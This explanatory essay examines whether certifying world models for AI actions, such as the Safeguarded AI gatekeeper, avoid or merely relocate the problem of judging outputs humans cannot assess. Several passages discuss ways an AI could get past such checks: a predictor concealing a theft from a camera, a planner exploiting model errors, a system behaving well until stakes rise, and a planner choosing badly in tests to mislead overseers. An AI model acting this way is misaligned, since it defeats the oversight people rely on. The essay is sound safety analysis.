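# Whether validating an AI-built world model avoids the problem of judging AI outputs that humans cannot assess

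## What a certifying world model is and which problem it is meant to solve

In AI safety research, a world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect the world outside it. A certifying world model is one that people use to decide whether the system's actions may go ahead. A computer checks each proposed action against the model and blocks any that fail. Several researchers want to build safe advanced AI around such a check because it would spare humans from judging, one by one, the actions of a system more capable than they are. An AI system would often have to build the model too, since some of the things the model must describe, such as human bodies, are too complicated for engineers to model by hand. Humans would then have to decide whether to trust the model, and there is disagreement about whether that would be any easier than judging the actions themselves.

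### Outputs that humans cannot judge

AI companies shape the behaviour of their systems partly by having people rate outputs and training the system towards the ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose outputs humans cannot reliably judge unaided, and the term also covers the proposed methods for doing so. The emphasis has shifted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions: in 2016 Amodei and colleagues described the task as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, and in 2022 Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform humans at most of the relevant skills. Paying for more hours of human attention can ease a shortage of oversight, but it is much less clear that extra hours help a judge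 who cannot understand the output.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, some of them on problems that had been open for many years. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of its writer tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. He knew the problem well, but could not judge the claimed solution by reading it. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The example is imperfect, since a patient reader may still be able to assess a badly written paper, and somebody did catch the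 sign error. But the ordinary procedure, in which a competent person reads the work and forms a view, was already running into difficulty.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect AI outputs to become harder to judge as the gap in ability between the system and its overseer grows. They argue that a superhuman system will choose outputs for reasons that humans would not grasp by default. They propose having AI systems reveal those reasons, for instance by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work. A human still judges the output, but with better help. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

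Mathematicians can instead have a computer check every step of a proof, if the proof is written in a language such as Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have a Lean version. Nobody needs to follow the steps of a proof checked this way, but people still have to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted and that it matters. The proposals for certifying world models apply this idea to actions. But a computer can't prove anything about an action's consequences until someone has written down how the world works.

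### Three components and an invented drug

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named a family of such proposals. Guaranteed safe AI combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give a quantitative guarantee about what an AI system will do. The paper, whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for highly capable systems, because testers can miss failures and because the conditions in which people use a system come to differ from those in which it was tested.

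In a hypothetical example, an AI system proposes drug molecules, and doctors may give a molecule to patients only if someone can certify that it causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 courses of treatment. The certificate relies on a mathematical model of human physiology built by a second AI system. The example resembles applications the paper lists, including a medical adviser whose world model covers the human body and a screening system whose world model relates molecular structure to disease.

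The **world model** takes a state of the world and an action, and outputs what may happen next, including both the new state and what the AI system would observe of it. In the drug case, the state is a patient with a certain age, kidney function and set of genes, and the action is a dose. The model outputs the patient's condition some hours later and what a blood test would show. Repeating this step gives a whole course of treatment. In the formal definition, the output is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, so that the model can represent two kinds of uncertainty. If the builder knows that 3% of patients carry some gene variant, that number can go straight into a distribution (Bayesian uncertainty). If nobody has grounds for any number, the builder can include several distributions and leave open which of them is right (Knightian uncertainty). The model doesn't have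 to describe everything, but it must cover every effect that bears on the safety specification.

The **safety specification** is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the terms of the world model. It takes the model and a policy (the rule the AI system uses to choose its actions) and returns a number between 0 and 1. Here the policy is to give this molecule at this dose, and the number is the probability of serious harm over the course of treatment. Someone has to define serious harm in terms of the model's variables, for example as liver failure or death within a year. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society decide the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation.

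The specification is also the reason for having a world model. Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between an AI system's inputs and outputs. It could check a rule like "Never output a molecule on this list of poisons", but not "Do not harm patients", because harm happens in the patient, several causal steps after the output.

The **verifier** takes the same policy and the same model, and computes or estimates the number that the specification defines. It may return a range of values. If the whole range lies below 0.0001, the molecule passes. The strongest results come with a formal proof, which a proof checker (a small program that mechanically confirms each step) can check without any medical knowledge. Where no one can find a proof, weaker results are also acceptable under the proposal, such as an estimate that gets closer to the true value the longer the computer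 runs.

One attraction of the design is that nobody needs to understand the AI system that invents the molecules. The system can even be untrustworthy, as long as every molecule it proposes must pass the verifier before reaching a patient.

### Why the guarantee holds only relative to the model

The verifier's only inputs are a policy and a model, so a proof that harm stays below 1 in 10,000 covers only the patients in the model. If the model lacks an enzyme that turns the molecule into a liver poison in a few real people, those people will fall ill even though the proof contains no mistake and the checker was right to accept it.

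Verification means showing, by proof or computation, that a system meets its specification according to the model. Validation means establishing that the model is accurate enough about the real world for its intended use. A model can therefore be valid for one use and not another. A physiology model that gets hair growth wrong may still be valid for certifying that a drug is safe for the liver, but useless for certifying that the drug doesn't cause hair loss.

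Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how the two combine. Suppose that the specification covers *n* steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that a policy meets the specification in the model, we should expect it to do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose, for example, that a treatment consists of 100 daily doses and, generously, that the proof rules out any serious harm in the model. The whole allowance of 1 in 10,000 is then left for errors in the model, so ε can be no more than about one in a million per day. Showing that ε is that low takes evidence about the model, which the proof does not supply, so the probability in the guarantee depends on how well somebody has validated the model.

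The authors reply that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself, which the verifier then takes into account. A model with a lot of uncertainty would give a weak guarantee, as it should. This helps with doubts the builder had, but less with the missing enzyme, because a builder who never thought of the enzyme may not have included uncertainty that covers it.

### Six levels of world model

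How much trust a world model deserves depends partly on how it was made and who has examined it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options in levels by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | What stands in for the world | Could an AI-built model get there? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No model; assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data and the code | There is no model to build |
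| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Yes |
| 2 | A learned system that generates many candidate causal models, which people test by seeing whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made | Yes |
| 3 | One or more causal models with explicit probabilities, which human experts in the field have fully audited | Yes, if the experts do the audit |
| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a faithful simplification of the laws of physics | Possibly, if it passes the extra checks |
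| 5 | No model; the specification must hold in every possible world | There is no model to build |

The authors discuss two main ways for AI to build the world model. Language models could write it as a probabilistic program, which is computer code that includes explicit probabilities. They think this could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result, and they name predictive accuracy as a main difficulty. Or a machine-learning system could infer a range of possible theories from data, which would give Level 2, or Level 4 with additional checks. The worry with this second approach is that many learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in situations unlike those in their data, which would likely include a newly invented molecule.

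The top levels of the scale are hard to reach for the drug model. Level 5 looks hopeless because there is always some conceivable body that the molecule would poison. Level 4 is difficult because, as the paper notes, even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans. The answer depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed because nobody can deduce them from physics. A single system can mix levels, so parts of the chemistry might rest on physics while the account of the immune system rests on something weaker. But the physiology as a whole would most plausibly be at Level 2 or 3.

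Testing at Level 2 means checking, for example, whether the system assigns a reasonable probability to the textbook account of how the liver breaks down paracetamol. A good result would show that the system has kept what pharmacologists already know, but it would provide little evidence about new mechanisms, which are a large part of the reason for using an AI system. Level 3 differs largely because it requires human experts to go through the model and find it sound. A better model-building AI might make their work easier, but by the definition of Level 3 it cannot do that work for them.

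### The gatekeeper

The best-known attempt to engineer this design is the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, describes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of an autonomous AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. Dalrymple planned to build it by adapting frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) for three jobs. Some would help write the specifications and the mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. Others would search for proofs. A training process would then turn a powerful model into an agent whose behaviour is easy to verify. On the scale above, the programme aimed at world models of Levels 2 to 4.

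Dalrymple wrote that teams of humans must audit the mathematical models because they are the "root of trust" for the certification, on which everything else relies. He concluded that the models must be written in a language that people can understand and proof software can handle. AI "copilots" of roughly human ability would help write the models under the supervision of experts in the field. The programme has since changed course, but its revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, still leaves the specifications and assumptions for humans to audit.

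Dalrymple also wanted the first applications to be in areas that scientists already understand in principle and can measure in enough detail, where the difficulty comes mainly from the large number of interacting parts. He suggested balancing an electricity grid, for example. Predicting a new molecule's effect on every kind of patient meets these conditions much less well, because some of the relevant biology is unknown and much of it is hard to observe in a living person. Drug safety is part of the long-term ambition of guaranteed safe AI, where the case for using superhuman systems is strong and human auditors have the least information to judge by.

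In the invented example, toxicologists used to judge whether a molecule would hurt people. Now the verifier checks the molecule, and the toxicologists have to judge the physiology model instead. Suppose the model is two million lines long and includes some mechanisms that appear in no textbook. The toxicologists are clearly better off in one way, because a single model serves for thousands of molecules and they can spend years on it. But someone still has to decide whether it is accurate enough to support a limit of 1 in 10,000, and critics hold that the model is just one more AI output that humans cannot assess.

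## The argument that the world model is itself an output humans cannot assess

One way to state the criticism is as four premises and a conclusion.

1. To certify an action, people need a model that predicts the action's safety-relevant consequences.
2. The consequences of a superhuman system's plans run through intermediate steps that humans do not foresee.
3. So the model must be about as capable as the planner at predicting those consequences.
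4. Humans cannot assess an artifact that capable.
5. So validating the model is scalable oversight again.

In the drug example, the planner is the AI system that invents molecules. Suppose it proposes a molecule that gut bacteria turn into a second compound, which then builds up in the livers of people with a rare variant of one protein. No toxicologist has thought of this route. A model that left out the bacteria or the protein would predict that the molecule is safe, so a useful model has to include both, along with every other route by which the planner's molecules might cause harm. Toxicologists who understood all those routes could judge the molecules themselves. Because they don't understand all the routes, they cannot assess the model either.

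Premise 3 needs the further assumption that predicting what a plan will do takes about as much ability as devising it. Premise 4 depends on what "assess" means, since a toxicologist who can't follow the model line by line might still have good reasons to trust it, such as a long record of correct predictions. The conclusion is nearly true by definition for anyone who accepts premise 4, so it is weaker than it sounds. It doesn't establish whether the model is easier or harder to judge than the molecules were.

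### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if the model's predictions were perfect, it would still be difficult to learn how to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes this as the core difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it represents about the world rather than what a human would believe. What it represents can include latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly, such as the true condition of a patient's liver.

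The centre's 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrates the problem with an AI system that protects a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. Before the system acts, a predictor takes the planned actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Humans watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond still appears to be there at the end. But a plan could let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would be accurate, and the humans would approve the plan. To predict the video correctly, the predictor would probably have to represent the theft somewhere in its internal calculations, but the humans don't know where to look or how to read what they find.

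One remedy is to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People would train it on cases where they know the answer. But two different reporters would get all of those cases right: one that translates what the predictor represents about the diamond, and one that works out what a human watching the video would say. They disagree only when the video fools the human, and humans can't supply correct answers for those cases.

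Language models show a mild version of the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of asking a model what happens if you break a mirror. A weaker model answers that the mirror is broken, and a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck, because it has learned more of what people say, including things that aren't true.

In the drug case, blood tests take the place of the camera. A damaged liver leaks certain enzymes into the blood, and doctors measure them to detect the damage. A molecule that poisoned the liver and also stopped it from making those enzymes would produce normal test results. A physiology model could predict these results correctly and still be useless for certification if the variable everyone took to mean "serious liver damage" actually tracked whether a doctor would diagnose it. The verifier would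 then give a valid proof that fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients will be diagnosed with serious liver damage, even if more of them would have it.

ELK therefore arises at premise 4. The safety specification has to refer to harm, so assessors have to determine which of the model's variables stands for harm, as well as whether the model predicts well. In the blood-test case, people misread a model that is right about the body, whereas a model that lacks an important enzyme is itself wrong.

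### Greenblatt and Skalse on capability

Both difficulties came up in 2024, when Dalrymple and colleagues presented their guaranteed safe AI paper on the online forum LessWrong. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the plan in the comments, and Joar Skalse, a co-author, replied.

Greenblatt understood the plan to be for people to build by hand a readable world model that predicted the world about as well as the AI system it was meant to check. He thought this was very unlikely to work, even with vast amounts of AI labour, though he allowed that it might be a reasonable long shot and that he might have some details wrong. He also thought that making the model cautious would not help much, because a model that couldn't distinguish safe code from code with a hidden vulnerability would have to block all code.

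Skalse replied that this description was inaccurate, because the model only had to predict the variables that matter for the safety specification well, within the range of outputs the AI system may produce. People did not have to build it by hand, and it did not have to predict as well as the AI system.

Greenblatt doubted that this restriction would save much work, because many intermediate variables can affect the ones in the specification. He compared it to promising a readable system for predicting the next word of a text, but only for scientific papers in lower case. Leaving out capital letters barely makes the task easier, because predicting the next word still requires understanding the science. Similarly, a model that only has to predict liver failure can ignore hair growth, but it must still account for the gut, the immune system, the patient's genes and any other medicines the patient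 takes.

Skalse answered that engineers can already prove some properties of a system without modelling most of the world. They can prove a cryptographic protocol unbreakable, under certain assumptions, without modelling the people who use it, and prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. A specification such as "the AI will never copy itself to an external computer" might likewise need only a modest model. More ambitious specifications would need more detail, but he saw no good reason to think that every interesting safety property would require a complete model of the world.

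Greenblatt agreed that such checks improve safety where they are possible. But he pointed out that engineers can already do them with existing tools, so the interesting cases are those that a world model could check and existing tools cannot. He thought a perfectly readable world model that was only as smart as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would be of no use, and concluded that a useful one would have to be smarter or have a very different profile of abilities. He could not think of a plausible case in which a world model greatly extended what people could check without itself being smart.

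Skalse's example of such a case was a detailed model of the human body, which might let people prove whether a chemical is harmful to ingest. Nobody has such a model now, but he thought people could plausibly create one fairly soon with AI tools. They could then use it to certify the work of AI systems that develop drugs, even if those systems contained much knowledge that the model left out. He agreed that a readable GPT-3 would do little for proving safety, because its abilities were wide but shallow and the job mostly calls for narrow, deep ones.

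In the drug example, a system that invents molecules may contain a great deal of knowledge about synthesis, manufacturing costs and patent law that the physiology model doesn't need, so Skalse is right that the model can be much less capable overall. But premise 3 only requires the model to match the planner on the consequences that matter for safety, and describing the model as "narrow but deep" comes close to conceding that it must. The bridge and protocol examples are stronger objections to the argument, because there the engineers can use a model that is shallow as well as narrow. Premise 3 is therefore false for some specifications, though not obviously for the limit of 1 in 10,000 on serious harm.

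### Greenblatt and Skalse on ELK

In the other half of the exchange, Greenblatt agreed that the plan would work under two conditions. People would need access to all the interesting latent variables of a predictor that could compete with the AI agent at predicting them, and they would need a formal definition of harm in terms of those variables. He didn't think the definition was essential, since humans could mostly look at the variables and judge harm for themselves. But he wrote that getting access to the variables "is just the ELK problem". In his view, all the interesting work was in knowing whether a predictor "thinks" that harm will result.

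Skalse accepted this argument for one way of building the model. If people train a black box (a system whose workings nobody can read) to predict raw observations and then try to extract the latent variables from it, they would probably have to solve ELK or something like it, and he was not optimistic about that. He gave two alternatives. People could train a black box to predict the latent variables directly, so that one of its outputs is the probability of harm. Or humans and language models could write the model together, which might make it readable from the start.

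Greenblatt objected that the success of the first alternative depends on how the model generalises. People can always train a system to predict whether the diamond is in the vault on examples they can label. But they may fail to identify the variable correctly in the cases where they will use the system, or the system may behave well only until the stakes are high. He added that if people could see all the right variables and had no such high-stakes failures to fear, ordinary training on human ratings would also work fine, as long as the raters could look at the variables.

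How much this problem affects the drug model depends on the kind of harm. Liver failure within a year usually becomes apparent eventually, so a hospital can label it, whereas a good enough fake might hide the theft of the diamond forever. Heart attacks are a harder case. Every heart attack among the patients gets a label, but heart attacks are also common without the drug, and nobody observes which ones the drug caused. Whether the drug caused a given heart attack is the latent variable here, and people would have to estimate it by comparing large groups of patients.

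The disagreement over the second alternative is partly about words. Greenblatt said he would count constructing a readable world model, from which people could extract the variables they want, as solving an ELK problem. Skalse regarded writing such a model as a way around ELK. Either way, someone has to produce the model, and someone has to confirm that its variables mean what they appear to mean. If a language model writes the code and names a variable `liver_failure`, the toxicologists also have to check that the variable represents liver failure.

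Skalse then explained that he was assuming the builders have access to the latent variables during training and use the model only in situations that are, in some sense, within the range of its training data. He also assumed that the world model itself would not act against them, which is a separate dispute. He used chess to argue that, even under these assumptions, a world model offers more than training on human ratings.

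Suppose people want to be sure that a chess AI cannot lose within *n* moves. They could have humans play against it to find ways to beat it, then retrain it on whatever they find, but it might still lose to a strategy no one had tried. Instead, they could train a second network to model the rules of chess, which are far easier to learn than good play. Ordinary statistics would give an upper limit on how often this network gets the rules wrong. A verifier could then prove that, according to the network, the AI cannot lose within *n* moves. During real games, they could compare the network's predictions with what happens and shut the AI down at the first mismatch. Skalse did not claim that this would be absolute proof, since the network would probably contain some errors and the chess AI might target them. But he expected a much stronger guarantee than the first method gives, with assumptions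 that are much easier to audit.

Chess is a good counterexample to premise 3, because the network that models the rules is much weaker at chess than the player it is used to certify. The rules of chess also stay the same however strong the player becomes. Human bodies likewise don't change when the molecule-inventing system improves, which supports Skalse's position. But a better system will propose stranger molecules, which will take the physiology model further from the data its builders trained and tested it on. Nobody yet knows the effects of a new kind of molecule, so the builders can't label them as easily as anyone can label a chess move legal or illegal. The drug case therefore casts doubt on two of Skalse's assumptions, that the builders can see the latent variables and that the model stays within the range of its training.

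### Whether a capable model might be readable

Some researchers reject premise 4 more directly. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that humans could learn to read the world model inside an advanced AI system, and that this would solve ELK. It relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the most efficient concepts for describing the world depend largely on the world itself, so different minds should arrive at the same ones. The essay also predicts that an advanced system will store its concepts in a consistent format, because many parts of the system have to use them. Anyone who worked out the format could read the whole model at once.

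The essay acknowledges that the evidence from existing language models is mixed. When researchers edited one model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower as if it were there, but did not mention the tower when the subject was Rome. A model with a single store of facts about Rome should have mentioned it. The essay's main explanations are that such a store exists but nobody has found it, or that it forms only in more capable systems.

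*Research Agenda*, a 2025 proposal for building standalone world models, responds to the objection that advanced models are inherently messy by arguing that people's world models are readable to their own minds. This is weak support for the drug model, because experienced doctors often recognise a very sick patient before they can explain how, and because the toxicologists would be reading a model that is not their own.

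In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Yoshua Bengio explains his approach of having the system express its latent variables in ordinary language. A variable might then be the sentence "this patient's liver is failing", which any doctor can read. The mirror example suggests that people would still need to check whether the probability attached to that sentence depends on the liver's actual condition or on what people would write about it.

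### Which premise each kind of validation disputes

The ways of validating a model differ in which part of the argument they deny.

| Step in the argument | How someone could dispute it | Kind of validation or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Certifying needs prediction | Limits on what can happen may be enough | Bounding instead of predicting |
| 2. Humans do not foresee the intermediate steps | People can check single mechanisms, and a computer can combine them | Modular review and proof checking |
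| 3. The model must match the planner | Checking a plan may take less ability than inventing it | Theorems on how capable a certifier must be |
| 4. Humans cannot assess such a model | People can have good grounds to trust what they cannot fully follow | Empirical testing, independent builders and the practices of science |
| 5. Validation is scalable oversight again | It may be, but in a form that existing methods can handle | AI-assisted review |

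The argument fails for any application where one of its premises is false, but that does not refute it for other applications. For example, a bound that works for a model of an electricity grid may be useless for a model of a liver.

### Avoiding the problem and moving it

Validating the world model avoids the original problem if humans can reliably make every judgement the guarantee still requires of them, without relying on AI outputs they cannot judge. It moves the problem if at least one of those judgements concerns an AI output that humans cannot reliably judge unaided. To apply this test, one can list the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct without further proof for the guarantee to hold, and ask whether a human could tell if each item was wrong. The answer should also hold as the planner improves. If every better planner needs a new and less comprehensible model,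 humans have to repeat the validation each time, with increasing difficulty.

Assessing the world model instead of each output can still be worthwhile. The model stays fixed during the review, whereas an AI agent keeps producing new actions and may need answers within seconds. People can also reuse the model. If toxicologists have 50,000 hours to review 5,000 molecules, they can spend 10 hours on each molecule, or spend all 50,000 on the model and use it for every molecule. Before anyone takes a new drug, they can also test the model's predictions against the known effects of medicines that patients already use.

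Reusing a world model can also make a mistake more harmful. A toxicologist who misjudges one molecule endangers the people who take it, but a mistake in the model can affect every certificate that depends on it. If a planner searches through enough molecules, it may reach one for which the model is wrong before reviewers have found the mistake.

For the invented drug, humans can judge part of the trusted base. Programmers can inspect a small proof checker, and doctors can debate the definition of serious harm in ordinary language. It is much less clear whether anyone can confirm that the model's variable for liver failure represents liver failure, or that the model includes every mechanism by which these molecules could cause it. As long as humans can't judge those two things, the certificate only moves the problem of judging AI outputs to the world model.

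## Whether the model must be as capable as the system it certifies

The third premise of the critics' argument, called parity here, is that a world model must predict the consequences of a superhuman system's plans about as well as the system does. Parity covers only the consequences that matter for the safety specification. If a much weaker model were enough, humans might be able to assess it after all.

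### Accepting enough of the safe actions

Let *A* be the set of actions the planner might propose, *S* the safe subset of *A*, and *C* the set the certifier accepts. *C* must lie entirely inside *S*, so that no unsafe action is accepted, and must contain enough useful actions to make the certifier worth using. *C* does not have to equal *S*. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this when they discuss "conservative" safety conditions, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety.

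Suppose the planner proposes 10,000 molecules for high blood pressure. Of these, 2,000 meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 on serious harm, and 50 of the 2,000 also work better than existing medicines. A certifier that accepts five of the 50 and nothing else would be a success, even though it rejects 1,995 safe molecules. It might accept only molecules that the body quickly breaks down into compounds common in food. A model that recognises such molecules may contain nothing about why they lower blood pressure. The planner, however, had to search a vast number of possible molecules for a few that act on the right protein and reach it in sufficient amounts.

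So the model only has to be capable enough to recognise the useful actions whose safety is easiest to establish. People can also ask the planner for molecules of that kind. Parity therefore seems much too strong a requirement, though it may still be necessary in some cases because *C* must contain something useful. If the model sorts molecules by certain features, and every useful safe molecule has the same features as some harmful one, the certifier has to reject all the useful safe molecules. Code with hidden vulnerabilities, which Greenblatt discussed, is a case like this.

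The easy cases may also be the less valuable ones. Chemists could probably have found and tested many of the molecules that turn into food compounds without a superhuman planner. If most of the benefit comes from molecules that work in unfamiliar ways, using a certifier that recognises only familiar ones removes most of the reason for building the planner.

### The law of requisite variety

Two results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, seem to support the view that the model must be as capable as the system it certifies. One is the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. It can be illustrated with a table that has a row for each disturbance that can hit a system, a column for each response a regulator can make, and the resulting outcome in each cell. If no column contains the same outcome twice, a regulator with *r* responses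 to *d* disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *d*/*r*. With 100 disturbances and 10 responses, at least 10 different outcomes remain. To keep the outcome constant, the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

The law doesn't rule out a simple certifier controlling a planner with an enormous repertoire, because blocking breaks the condition on the columns. Blocking has the same outcome for every molecule, which is that nobody takes it, so this one response is enough to prevent all harm from new molecules. To be useful, a certifier must also be able to approve molecules, and it needs enough information to approve some of the safe ones. The law doesn't determine how much information that is.

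Ashby's law matters more where blocking is itself dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling a self-driving car's controller on the road would be unsafe, and they call for a trustworthy backup system in such cases. The backup needs different responses for a motorway and a crossing, so it is a regulator in Ashby's sense. But the range of responses it needs depends on the situations it has to rescue the car from, and stopping safely takes fewer skills than driving across a city.

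### The good regulator theorem

The other result is stronger, at least by its title. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that controlling a complex system requires modelling it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* presents the claim as a stronger version of requisite variety, in which a regulator needs a model of the system as well as enough responses.

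In the set-up, a system produces events, a regulator responds to them, and the event and response together determine the outcome. The probabilities of the events are fixed. A regulator is defined by the probability it gives each response to each event. Conant and Ashby count it as optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, −Σ *p* log *p*. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

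The proof first shows that every response an optimal regulator gives to a particular event must lead to the same outcome. If it gave two responses to the same event that led to different outcomes, shifting a little probability from one response to the other would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven. That would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. The choice among its responses to an event therefore makes no difference, and one can pick any of them and use it every time. The result is a regulator with a single fixed response to each event, which is mathematically a mapping from events to responses. Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator and regard the mapping as a model of the system.

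They prove, then, that an optimal regulator never needs to randomise. They acknowledge that other regulators can do just as well without being models, but consider those unnecessarily complex. The proof doesn't require the regulator to predict anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that the mapping from events to responses could even be constant. A certifier that blocks every molecule has such a mapping and always produces the same outcome, so by this definition it is both an optimal regulator and a model of the molecules. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since a regulator that gave every patient liver failure would have an entropy of zero.

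People still credit the theorem with proving more than this. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* counts over 1,700 citations of the 1970 paper and notes that people dispute whether the paper shows what its title claims. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* says the title and summary may be the most misleading its writer has seen on a mathematics paper. Yet *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which rejects the use of the theorem as evidence for machine consciousness, accepts that the theorem "establishes that the model must be present".

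*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different version that does apply to every good regulator. Someone chooses which joint states of the agent and its environment are acceptable, and the agent is a good regulator if some of those states form a set that the two never leave once in it. An observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with what the agent senses. But the observer supplies part of this interpretation, and the model may be trivial. This is how the paper accounts for simple artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. The certifier that blocks everything can have a trivial model too, so this version sets no minimum on how much a certifier must be able to predict.

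### What capable agents must contain

For agents that can pursue many different goals over many steps, there is a theorem about prediction in the ordinary sense. Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, consider an environment with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, in which the agent can see the full state and can get from any state to any other. People give the agent goals that consist of up to *n* steps in order. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate *Q* of each transition probability *P*, with an error of at most:

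|*Q* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is like working out a coin's bias by offering bets to an expert gambler. Suppose someone wants to know how often a dose moves a patient from one state to another. They let the agent choose between two goals: give the dose a set number of times in the first state and see the change at most *k* times, or see it more than *k* times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen, so nobody has to carry out the rest. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so the value of *k* at which its choice switches reveals the probability without anyone having to look inside the agent.

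Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random, and showed that an agent needs to manage far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed. ARIA, the agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, funded his work.

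These theorems apply to the planner, which pursues goals over many steps, and place no requirement on a certifier that only answers yes or no about a molecule. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a model. And although the theorems show that a capable planner must contain a good predictive model, they don't show that a good predictive model must be as capable as the planner, as the critics' argument requires.

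The certifier may need to know more than the planner about rare events. Suppose some reaction in the liver has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and an agent is perfect (δ = 0) at goals of up to 101 steps. The bound then allows an error of about 0.0014, 14 times the probability itself. For the bound to fall to 1 in 10,000, the agent would have to be perfect at goals of about 20,000 steps. According to the paper, agents can be competent without having learned about rare transitions. A planner that reliably finds molecules to lower blood pressure might contain no information about the liver reaction and accidentally propose a poison. To block it, the certifier would need a better model of that reaction than the planner has.

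Richens and colleagues see a possible safety benefit in extracting a world model from an agent. If this can be done with any sufficiently capable agent, and the model becomes more accurate as the agent improves, the certifying model could keep up with the planner. The model would then be capable enough, but much of the validation would remain. The extraction starts from a list of states, so someone must already know which of them count as liver failure. The error bound also assumes that the agent tries to achieve the goals people give it. If an untrustworthy planner chose badly in the few tests that would expose a harmful mechanism, the bound would no longer hold.

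### Checking and finding

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Someone who cannot solve a sudoku can still see whether a completed grid follows the rules. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding an algorithm and a proof that it complies with a specification to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than confirming that something is a needle. A program of a few hundred lines can check the proof.

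This works for proofs because a proof contains everything the checker needs, but a molecule doesn't come with a list of everything it will do in the body. In medicine, checking that a molecule is safe may well be harder than finding one that works, because safety is a more general claim. The planner only has to find one mechanism by which a molecule can lower blood pressure, while the checker has to rule out every mechanism by which it could cause serious harm too often. The painkiller Vioxx did relieve pain, but Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

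With a proof, a computer can check the claim about every mechanism, but only for the mechanisms in the model. Checking is therefore easy once someone has built an adequate model. The claim that the model must be as capable as the system it certifies, however, is about what an adequate model must contain.

### Predicting a result without the steps

People can sometimes predict how a plan will end without being able to follow it. *Belief in Intelligence* describes a weak chess player who would guess exactly the same moves for Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, as for a lesser grandmaster. Such a player can still expect Kasparov to win. So even if humans cannot foresee the intermediate steps of a superhuman plan, it doesn't immediately follow that only an equally capable model could predict whether the plan is safe.

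Skalse made a related point in his exchange with Greenblatt. The chance that a randomly chosen building on earth has any particular floor plan may be less than one in a million, but it almost certainly has a door and a roof. A model can likewise be very uncertain about details and still be right about the one fact the specification mentions.

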